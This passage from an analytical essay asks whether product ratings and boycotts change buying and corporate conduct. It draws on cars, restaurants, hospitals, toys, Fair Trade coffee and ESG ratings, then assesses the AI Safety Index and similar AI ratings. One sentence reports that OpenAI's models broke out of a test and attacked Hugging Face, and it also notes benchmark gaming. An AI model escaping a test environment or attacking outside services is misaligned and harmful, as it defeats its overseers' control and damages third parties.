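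Raters try to correct for this by adjusting for how sick the patients were, but they can only adjust for what is in the records. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 frail ones, of whom 20% die. On average, 3.8 of her patients die. If the records capture only half of the frail patients' risk, the rater expects 2.8 deaths, and the surgeon looks about 36% worse than she should. If she refuses the frail patients, she averages 1.8 deaths, which is what the rater expects, so her rating improves without any change in her surgery.

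Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite tested this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly patients in the two states with those elsewhere, before and after the report cards. They included everyone admitted with a heart attack, not only those who had surgery, so that hospitals couldn't hide the harm by leaving sick patients out of the count. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also led providers to avoid sicker patients. Overall, costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sickest. The economists concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

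Susan Feng Lu (2012) found that after the American government started publishing quality scores for nursing homes, the homes improved on the published measures but got worse on some unpublished ones. Dranove and Jin's 2010 review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treats this kind of gaming as a general hazard of publishing quality scores.

### The toy recalls of 2007

Unlike a rating, a recall identifies one dangerous product and takes it off the market, so anyone who buys less afterwards is reacting to doubts about the products that remain. In 2007, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission recalled many toys, mostly because of lead in the paint, and almost all of them came from China. Freedman and colleagues' working paper lists 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 in 2006. The published version, *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover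 Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012), gives 212 for 2007 but reaches the same main conclusions. The detailed figures below are from the working paper.

They studied monthly sales of toys for babies and preschool children from 2005 to 2007, focusing on Christmas, when people buy most toys. When a manufacturer recalled toys in one category, such as vehicles, its Christmas sales in that category were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. Its sales in other categories didn't fall, and may have risen.

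Manufacturers with no recalls also lost sales, selling about 25% fewer toys than at Christmas 2005. This is the least certain of the results, because when every toymaker is affected there is no unaffected one to compare them with. The estimate depends on 2007 having been an otherwise normal year. Freedman and colleagues point out that book sales were flat and video game sales rose sharply, so families hadn't stopped spending in general.

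The losses had little to do with who was at fault. Mattel had 12 recalls, yet its Christmas sales fell 18% from the year before, after an adjustment for how well each year had started, while the whole market fell 25%. Mattel sold many kinds of toy, so a parent who avoided one of its products could easily end up buying another. RC2, which made wooden Thomas the Tank Engine trains with lead in the paint, depended much more on toy vehicles. Its sales of Thomas vehicles fell 58.5%, and other companies' sales of Thomas vehicles fell 42.9%, although they hadn't made the recalled trains. Tomy, which also specialised in vehicles, did worse than the market despite having no recalls.

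Parents may not have known which company made which toys. A shopper who has heard that Thomas trains contain lead will probably avoid other Thomas toys, but may not know that Mattel owns Fisher-Price. News coverage also made a difference. Recalls that got more than 100 newspaper stories in the following month were associated with a drop of about 35% in sales in the affected category, while those with fewer than 10 had no measurable effect. However, all the most heavily covered recalls were Mattel's, so the company's fame may explain part of the difference.

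These buyers acted on what they had said, unlike most people who tell pollsters they want safer AI. In a Harris poll in October 2007, 33% said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas because of the recalls. Spending fell less than the number of toys bought, which suggests that parents switched to more expensive toys, perhaps because they thought these were safer.

It's less clear that lost sales made toys safer, because Freedman and colleagues studied sales, not the amount of lead in toys. The clearest change came from Congress, which responded to the scandal in 2008 with a law that set strict limits on lead and required independent testing of children's products.

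Companies gain less from being careful when a rival's recall also hurts their sales. Suppose a toymaker normally sells $100 million of toys and spends $10 million making sure they contain no lead. If a rival's recall still costs it $25 million in sales, the testing protects it only from the further losses that its own recall would have caused. A careful company therefore has good reason to want a law that binds its rivals. AI companies could face the same problem if one company's accident convinces customers that chatbots in general are dangerous, because some customers would then give up chatbots instead of switching to a safer one.

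### Which conditions mattered

Supporters of ratings often say the best ones succeed because they use a single simple measure, they concern harm to the buyer, people see them when they are about to buy, and the seller can fix the problem cheaply. Ratings in the four industries had these features to different degrees.

| | Cars | Restaurants | Hospitals | Toy recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple measure | Stars or grades | A, B or C | Rankings, death rates | None |
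| Who is at risk | Occupants, but also pedestrians | The diner | The patient | The buyer's child |
| Visible when buying | On American price labels since 2007 | In the window | Rarely | No, but widely reported |
| Cheap to fix | No | Often | Seldom | Probably |
| Change in buying | Hard to isolate | Towards A grades | Very little | Large fall, even for makers without recalls |
| Change in products | Stronger structures | Higher scores, no proven fall in illness | Better care in Wisconsin, avoidance of sick patients in New York and Pennsylvania | Clearest after a new law |

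A simple measure helps buyers, but it also gives sellers a precise target. The small-overlap test and the surgical death rates were both easy to understand, and some carmakers and surgeons found ways to do well on them without protecting everyone. A single grade also suits some products better than others. Diners broadly agree on what a clean kitchen is, but Phillip Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a standard rating of health insurers would work less well, because some customers want the lowest price and others the best care. He also expected insurers to try to raise their grades even if the criteria weren't the right ones. A single grade would probably work less well for chatbots too, because people use them for so many different purposes.

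People seem to change what they buy almost only when the danger is to themselves or their children, and even then they don't always. Diners and parents reacted strongly to such dangers. Patients had the most at stake but hardly changed their choices, because they had little real choice. None of the four industries offers a clear case of buyers switching in large numbers to protect strangers, and the slow progress on pedestrian safety suggests that carmakers didn't expect them to.

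Showing a rating at the point of sale matters much more for changing what people buy than for changing the product. In Los Angeles, restaurants' revenue followed their hygiene only once the grades were posted in their windows, and Yelp's warning had an effect beyond that of the score alone. The toy recalls are a partial exception because heavy news coverage reached parents before they got to the shop, but ratings can't rely on such coverage every year. The Wisconsin hospitals, however, improved without any shift in where patients went.

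Cheap fixes helped restaurants raise their grades. Under the Los Angeles rules, a restaurant lost 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with a score of 79 could correct all three and reach 91, moving from a C to an A. Later in 1998, owners could also pay $161 for a new inspection instead of waiting months for the next one. On Jin and Leslie's figures, an average restaurant took in about $17,000 more a year with an A than with a C.

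Ratings can change products even when the changes are expensive, as when carmakers redesigned whole vehicle structures for the small-overlap crash test. It matters more whether companies have an easier way to raise their scores than fixing the problem. A restaurant can hardly get a better grade from an honest inspector without cleaning up, but a surgeon can improve her figures by turning away a high-risk patient. AI companies have a shortcut too, because publishing a safety policy costs far less than delaying a launch to follow it. A rating that gives credit for publishing a policy may therefore lead companies to publish one without following it.

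## Did sustainability ratings and boycotts change buying and corporate conduct?

Sustainability ratings are a closer comparison for much of AI safety than crash tests or restaurant grades, which mostly warn buyers about dangers to themselves. Sustainability ratings mostly concern harm to other people, such as badly paid farmers or families who live near a chemical plant. Likewise, the victims of a misused model are often people who never used it.

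Sustainability ratings also resemble AI safety ratings in what they cover. A hygiene grade describes the kitchen that cooks the customer's dinner, but a sustainability rating usually covers a whole company, including factories that have nothing to do with the item a shopper is buying. Similarly, a company may lose marks in an AI safety rating for how it guards its most dangerous research, which makes no difference to a subscriber who wants help with a spreadsheet.

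Investors are the main users of company sustainability ratings, usually called ESG (environmental, social and governance) ratings. Shoppers are more likely to see an ethical label on a single product.

### Coffee that benefits a stranger

Fair Trade rules guarantee certified coffee farmers a minimum price for their crop and forbid forced and child labour. The rules don't change how the coffee tastes, so the customer gets nothing for herself except perhaps the satisfaction of helping. She also can't check whether the farm follows them, which makes fair treatment of workers and farmers a credence quality.

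Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested the Fair Trade label in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They chose the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, French Roast and a cheaper blend. After removing other mentions of Fair Trade from that part of the store, they put a Fair Trade label on the coffees' bulk bins in half the stores. In the other half they used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand name, because any new sticker might attract attention. After four weeks the stores swapped labels, so the researchers could compare the two labels within each store.

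In a second experiment, every store displayed a Fair Trade label, and half also charged $1 a pound more and told customers that the higher price supported Fair Trade.

| | French Roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Effect of the label on sales | +8% | +13% |
| Effect of charging $1 more, with the label | +2% | −30% |

The label alone raised combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%. Some of the increase came from shoppers switching from other coffees, as sales of an unlabelled French Roast fell by 9%.

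Sales of French Roast held steady when its price rose by 8% with the Fair Trade message. Earlier promotions suggest that such a rise would normally have cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper blend, however, fell about as much as they would have without the label. Some of its buyers probably switched to the only other coffee that still cost $10.99, although the rise in that coffee's sales could be due to chance.

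This comes close to the test that the surveys of chatbot users lacked, because the label promised a benefit only to strangers and some shoppers paid for it with their own money. But their decision was easier than choosing an AI company. The alternative was in the next bin, and each bag helped a farmer a little whatever other shoppers did. A single subscriber who leaves an AI company hardly changes a risk that everyone shares.

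### What shoppers say and what they buy

Ethical products seem to have much wider support in surveys than in sales. In a 2006 survey cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said at least a dollar more. Fair Trade had only a little over 3% of the retail coffee market. In a 1999 survey, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if they knew it wasn't made in a sweatshop. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, point out that the actual market for such clothes is small.

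The coffee experiment narrows this gap less than it seems to. Fifty cents was about 16% of the average price of coffee at the time of the 2006 survey, and a dollar was nearly a third. The experiment raised prices by only 8 or 9%, and its customers were already buying coffee that cost more than three times that average. Roughly half the people in the stores' neighbourhoods had a university degree. Although these shoppers were probably more willing than most to pay extra for coffee, some of them still wouldn't do so.

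Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate in surveys because they want to look good. Sales may also be low because many shoppers never saw a certified product or didn't notice the label. The experiment partly supports this second explanation, since customers bought more of the same coffee when its bin had a clear Fair Trade label. If that explanation is right, a visible rating could win some customers for a safer AI company, provided its product was as good and cost about the same. It would win far fewer if users had to pay noticeably more or accept worse answers.

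Retailers can sometimes absorb the cost of certification because it adds so little to the final price. Before the experiment, the grocery chain charged no more for Fair Trade coffee than for similar coffees. The cost of a long delay to a model launch is much harder for an AI company to absorb.

### Investors and Morningstar's globes

In March 2016 Morningstar, a company that rates investment funds, began giving funds between one and five globes for sustainability, based on the ESG ratings of the companies whose shares each fund held. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, used the sudden introduction of the globes to test whether investors cared about sustainability. The funds were just as sustainable as they had been the month before, but anyone could now easily see how they compared.

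Investors took more than $12 billion out of the funds with the lowest rating and put more than $24 billion into those with the highest. Together, these flows came to roughly half a per cent of the about $8 trillion held in the affected market, but they were large for the funds that gained or lost the money.

Hartzmark and Sussman found that investors reacted to ratings of one globe and five globes but ignored those in between, as well as the more detailed scores behind the ratings. A fund manager with two globes therefore had little reason to work for a third. An AI company with a middling grade may likewise have little reason to improve, especially if no company gets an A.

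Some of the money may have come from investors who hoped to get richer rather than to help others. In an accompanying experiment, people expected funds with more globes to perform better, though *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* found no evidence that these funds did. Investing for profit hardly weakens a rating's influence as long as people believe that higher-rated funds perform better, but investors who chase returns will leave if the returns disappoint.

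Moving money between funds also affects companies only indirectly. When an investor sells a fund, the fund sells shares, and somebody else buys them. The sales put pressure on the companies only if they lower the share price or managers worry that they might.

### Pollution figures in the newspaper

American factories had already faced that kind of pressure in the late 1980s. In 1984, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded two years later with a law that made factories report how much they released of each of several hundred toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the amounts in the Toxics Release Inventory since June 1989. Anyone can use the inventory to rank polluters, though it contains no grades.

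*Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton's study of the first release, found that the more pollution a company had reported, the more likely journalists were to write about it. The release also gave investors new information, and companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. Shareholders had selfish reasons to care, because a heavy polluter may face clean-up bills, lawsuits and stricter rules.

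Two years later, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose share prices had fallen furthest went on to cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Pressure from shoppers is unlikely to explain these cuts. Many of the factories sold chemicals or parts to other manufacturers, and the inventory listed plants, not products, so shoppers would have struggled to connect it with the products they bought.

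It's harder to say how much of the improvement was due to shareholders, because neighbours, regulators and the companies' own executives saw the same figures. Monsanto's chief executive promised in 1988 to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%, a year before the public or investors could see the national data. He may have wanted to act before the bad publicity came.

King and Soule (2007) found in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* that protests against companies hurt share prices more when they gave investors unexpected information. An AI rating that mostly summarises well-known scandals might therefore affect investors less than one that reveals new test results. A company without publicly traded shares has no daily share price to fall, but it still needs to raise money from investors, who can read the rating.

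### Which companies improve after a bad grade

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) tested whether a poor rating changes what a company does. It used environmental ratings from KLD, an American agency that listed companies' strengths and concerns for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. In the early 2000s, KLD began rating many more companies without their asking. The newly rated companies that got poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did.

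Most of the difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries, where a bad rating might attract officials' attention, and companies that could improve cheaply. Both results make sense if managers compare the cost of a fix with the trouble it would save them. They also suggest that a poor safety rating will change an AI company's conduct less when regulation is weak and fixing the problem requires an expensive delay.

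Dirty companies have more room to improve than clean ones, so they might have caught up a little even without KLD's ratings. KLD's expansion helps to rule this out because it gives a date after which the ratings could have had an effect. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) also used the expansion, tracking the toxic emissions of companies that KLD added between 2001 and 2004. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, they found that being rated affected a company's emissions whatever its rating. They also argued that ratings can influence a company indirectly, through the number of rated competitors it has.

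Good ratings may make companies behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that favourably rated companies went on to perform worse because the ratings led them to do less. If this also happens today, ratings will narrow the gap between the best and worst companies without improving the average very much. It would be a serious problem if a good grade made the leading AI company on safety relax, because that company may also build some of the most capable models.

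### When raters disagree

To improve its rating, a company has to know what the rating agencies reward. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ESG ratings of 924 companies by six well-known agencies, including KLD. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. MIT Sloan reported an average of 0.61 from an earlier version of the study that covered five agencies.

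Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. If scores follow a bell curve, the ESG ratings' correlation of 0.54 means that about a third of companies are above average according to one agency and below average according to another. At 0.99, this happens to about one company in 20. Credit agencies have an easier task because they all try to predict whether a borrower will fail to pay, while ESG agencies first have to decide what good conduct is.

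To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices and lobbying. They then worked out how much each category counted towards each agency's rating and divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source | Share of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits |
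| Scope | 38% | One agency considers lobbying, another leaves it out |
| Weight | 6% | Both consider labour practices and lobbying, but one cares more about labour |

More than half of the disagreement among raters arose when agencies tried to measure the same thing, so agreeing on how much each category should count would do very little to reduce it. Different values, which people often assume cause the disagreement, may well explain why agencies cover different categories and weight them differently.

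Part of the measurement problem came from the agencies' general impressions of a company. An agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others too. This tendency explained 15% of the variation in category scores, even after allowing for the company and the category. A company with a poor image might therefore get less credit for fixing a real problem than a company the agency already admired.

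Disagreement among raters also gives companies less reason to improve. Suppose a new safeguard costs a company $6 million a year, and an upgrade from any one of six agencies would bring in $2 million a year. If all six would upgrade the company, it gains $12 million and adopts the safeguard. But if two agencies don't consider that risk and two others measure it in a way that misses the safeguard, the company gains only $4 million and doesn't adopt it. An AI company with conflicting grades could make the same calculation, or just advertise its best grade.

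Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every rating agency use the same method, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, discourage research into better ones and make it easier for companies to manipulate their scores. New York's surgeons, for example, could improve their published death rates by refusing frail patients because everyone knew which number counted. A company rated by six different methods can't raise all its scores with one trick. Agencies probably do best to agree on the basic facts, such as how much a factory emits, and compete to interpret them.

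### Why companies give in to boycotts

Boycotts are a harder test of the selection route than labels, because the organisers try to persuade customers to leave one company until it changes. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger for companies whose reputation had recently declined.

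King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racist. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority-owned businesses. The success rate for all boycotts is presumably much lower, since most never reach a national newspaper.

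Lost sales don't seem to be the main reason companies give in to boycotts. In an interview with the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King said the typical boycott "doesn't have much impact on sales revenue". Some people who denounce a company keep buying from it out of habit, and others were never its customers, like the animal-rights activists who boycott KFC. QuitGPT resembled the successful boycotts King studied. OpenAI amended its contract amid heavy publicity, although it turned out to have lost few users.

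*Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) describes the Earth Island Institute's boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna, whose suppliers used fishing methods that killed dolphins. The institute's director wanted the public to associate the killing of dolphins with a company that presented itself as caring and health-conscious. He didn't claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce sales. In April 1990, partly because of bad publicity, Heinz agreed to stop selling tuna caught that way, and the dolphin-safe label appeared. Research cited by Hainmueller and colleagues found that tuna then gained a substantially larger share of the market for canned fish and meat.

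Investors may also react to the publicity. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives figures from King's study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% when activists announced a boycott, and by another 0.7% for each day of national press coverage. The daily fall would be $70 million for a company worth $10 billion. Companies near the top of *Fortune*'s list of the most admired firms got 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones, and King advised the highly ranked companies to concede early.

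These studies can't completely separate the effect of publicity from the effect of sales. A manager who sees a boycott on the front page may give in because she expects customers to leave later. Newspapers may also write more about boycotts that look likely to succeed, or about companies already in trouble, which would make the coverage seem more influential than it is. King's evidence is stronger on when companies concede than on what their managers feared.

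The data also end in 2005. By 2017, after a rush of political boycotts, King wondered whether the public could still focus on any one of them for long, and thought that some companies might do better to wait. Werner (2017), in *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts*, argued that political polarisation was making boycotts less effective. A company's supporters may respond with a "buycott", deliberately buying more from it. The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A had record one-day sales when its customers rallied against a boycott. Safety campaigns against AI companies could meet the same resistance if people come to see the campaigns as partisan.

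### Better conduct or better reports

Companies can also respond to bad publicity without changing what their critics complained about. In 1990, after a Christian group had boycotted Burger King for two months for sponsoring television programmes it considered immoral, the company ran expensive newspaper advertisements defending its support for traditional American values on television. McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts and found that companies usually reacted by publicising more of their good works, such as charitable donations or environmental projects, and that the increase was larger when the boycott got more media attention. Media attention, which makes companies more likely to concede, therefore also makes them more likely to publicise their good works. If a rating included such announcements, both responses would count towards it as progress.

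In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel checked whether KLD's ratings made this mistake by comparing its environmental ratings with companies' pollution and environmental violations. The "concerns" that KLD listed summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. The "strengths", which included having pollution-prevention programmes, did not accurately predict either. Investors who wanted to avoid polluters would have done better to use only the concerns.

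But even pollution figures can be misleading if the polluter supplies them. Factories estimate their own emissions for the Toxics Release Inventory, and the EPA seldom measures them at the chimney. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared these estimates with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the large reductions factories reported did not always match the readings.

They also looked at the numbers' first digits. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% start with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings fitted the pattern but the factories' reports did not, which suggests that some factories were reporting inaccurately. Konar and Cohen used the same self-reported inventory, as did Chatterji and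 Toffel, so some of the improvement these studies found after bad publicity and poor ratings may not have been real.

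## What do AI safety ratings measure, and have companies changed because of them?

AI safety ratings also rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. The best known is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published four times since December 2024. As of October 2026, the current edition was Summer 2026, published in July. The index is meant mainly to change companies' conduct. By making their practices easy to compare, the institute hopes to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

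### How the institute grades a company

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff collected evidence until 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and other public material. They also sent each company a survey about matters that firms seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded each company in six domains, which cover 37 indicators.

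| Domain | Indicators | What the experts look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The company's published plan for managing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
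| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, positions on new laws |

Each expert decides how much each indicator counts within a domain. In the 2025 editions, the institute then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight. If an expert weighted a domain's indicators equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each Information Sharing indicator less than 2%.

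The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify what companies claim, and calls this "a significant limitation". It also struggles to distinguish companies with poor practices from those that have good practices but don't disclose them. Both get low grades, so a company can raise its score just by publishing what it already does.

### Four editions of scores

Six companies have appeared in every edition. The scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

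| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
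| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| *Indicators* | *42* | *33* | *35* | *37* |
| *Reviewers* | *7* | *6* | *8* | *7* |

The average for these six companies rose from 1.25 to 1.74 over the first three editions, then fell to 1.63. These averages are only a rough guide to the companies' conduct, because the institute kept changing the indicators and only four reviewers served on all four panels.

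OpenAI's score rose the most, from 1.32 to 2.10. OpenAI had refused to take part in the first edition, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) deducted one grade step in a single domain from companies that didn't engage with the survey. That would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by less than 0.1 points, so most of the rise must have come from either better evidence about the company or the new set of indicators.

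A change of method may also explain some of the swings in the Chinese companies' scores. Between July and December 2025, Z.ai's score nearly doubled and DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02, but the companies themselves may have changed much less. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI regulation for the first time, because it worried that they had been judging Chinese companies by American and British customs.

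OpenAI's fall from C+ to C in July 2026 means almost nothing. The published grades appear to be rounded down, with a C+ starting at 2.3, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered OpenAI's grade. Google DeepMind dropped more than twice as much and kept its C. If four experts grade every domain, a company's overall score is the average of 24 grades, and lowering two or three of them by one step would reduce it by about 0.03. Two reviewers had also left the panel since December and one had joined, which could easily have caused a change of that size.

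### Other ratings of AI companies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies on their published safety policies. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic led with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). By contrast, the AI Safety Index put DeepMind well ahead of Meta in July 2025. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because it made few solid commitments in its policies. The two ratings disagree partly because the Index gives more credit for research. ESG ratings also disagree partly because they measure different things.

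*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are based on work by Campos and others and adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each score comes with supporting quotations and reasons.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, measures how much developers disclose. A company could score well by fully describing a risky model, so the index is a poor guide to which model is less dangerous, though it is a useful check on secrecy.

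Common Sense Media rates the AI products that children use. Dixon writes that since 2023 it has assessed products including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI against principles such as fairness, privacy and human connection. Its intended readers include parents and teachers.

Some of the ratings use material from others. The AI Safety Index takes its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, although its own panel does the scoring. The index's first edition also used Stanford's transparency results as an indicator. If the same company comes first in several ratings, those ratings may be based on the same evidence.

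### Can a buyer use the grades?

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advises readers to use the Index to judge how a supplier governs itself, not to rank products. The list of indicators supports this. In the Winter 2025 edition, only 4 of the 35 indicators measured how the models themselves behaved on safety benchmarks. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in that domain equally, they made up about a tenth of the overall score. One reviewer wanted readers to take even these results "with a grain of salt", because the benchmarks are narrow and companies sometimes game them.

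A buyer who cares mostly about the product might rank the companies differently from the overall ratings. In July 2026 Meta came fourth overall but got only a D- for Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which ranked below it, each got a C-. A parent would learn more from the reviewers' comments than from the grades. In December 2025, for example, reviewers told OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis linked to its chatbot.

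The grades also go out of date quickly. The Winter 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all four companies had released newer models by the time it came out in early December. A company's habits change more slowly than its products, so the grades are more useful to a business choosing a supplier for several years than to someone choosing a chatbot this month.

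For a buyer who wants to protect other people, a company's overall practices matter more than the particular product, and the Index is meant to assess those practices. But the companies that make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini received grades of C+, C and C, which give a buyer little reason to switch.

It is also unclear how well the grades predict harm. In December 2025, the reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms, weeks before people began using Grok to undress others in photos. In July 2026, however, they ranked OpenAI first for Risk Assessment, praising its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Risk Assessment covers what a company tests for and how openly it does so. OpenAI may well have deserved its ranking by those criteria, but a buyer could easily have taken it to mean that the tests were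 safe.

An overall grade can also hide the one thing a buyer cares about. Many people tried Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic again got the best grade in July. Yet the panel criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. Sabina Nong, who led the work of collecting evidence for the Index, told Krishan that even if Claude had made a mistake in the strike, it would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, which don't rule out help with choosing targets.

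### Are the graders biased?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several members of its panel share its concerns. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models. TIME says 30,000 people signed it. One panel member, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

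The choice of indicators raises a similar concern, because a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. In December 2025, one indicator was whether a company had endorsed a statement the institute had issued two months earlier. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it's safe and controllable. This indicator probably had little effect on the overall score, at most 0.07 points if reviewers weighted the ten indicators in its domain equally.

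In reply, the Future of Life Institute says it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also has them grade companies against fixed standards rather than just rank them. It admits that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably affect their judgement. A panel of industry employees would have a more obvious conflict, and experts with neither company ties nor strong opinions about AI risk may be hard to find.

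The panel's concerns probably affect how harsh the grades are more than which company comes first. Strong views about catastrophe should matter most in the Existential Safety domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in July 2026, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. Assuming the institute still weights the domains equally, leaving this one out would raise Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI to a C+ without changing the order of the top three. Someone who thinks these dangers are exaggerated can therefore still learn something from the ranking.

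Mistral, which came last in its first appearance, had a different complaint. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and modify them. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises this approach, because its business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

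Tegmark replied that Mistral had ignored the institute's survey. "We reached out many, many times," he says in an AFP report published by NDTV as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. His reply doesn't address Mistral's point, but the scores are some evidence against it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish open models, and both scored higher than xAI, whose models Krishan describes as closed. Mistral also lost marks for reasons unrelated to open weights, such as not publishing a safety framework.

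Mistral's argument works best for customers who want the model to be safe. A bank can add controls to an open model, but a criminal can also remove controls from one, which is why reviewers criticised Meta in 2024 for publishing its model weights. Raters could reasonably score open models more leniently if they considered only harm to users, but they have to account for criminal use if they include harm to third parties.

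### What got better and what got worse

Published safety frameworks are the clearest improvement. In December 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the only rated companies with one. Meta and xAI had published theirs by December 2025. The four other companies in the 2026 edition still had none, including Z.ai, which had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write one.

The next table shows how four companies' grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026.

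| Domain | Anthropic | Meta | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | B → C+ | D → D+ | D+ → F | D → D- |
| Current Harms | C+ → B- | D+ → D- | D → C- | F → F |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ → B- | D+ → C- | D- → D- | D+ → D |
| Existential Safety | D → D+ | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance & Accountability | B- → B | D → D+ | D → F | D → F |
| Information Sharing | A- → B+ | D- → D+ | C- → D | C → D |

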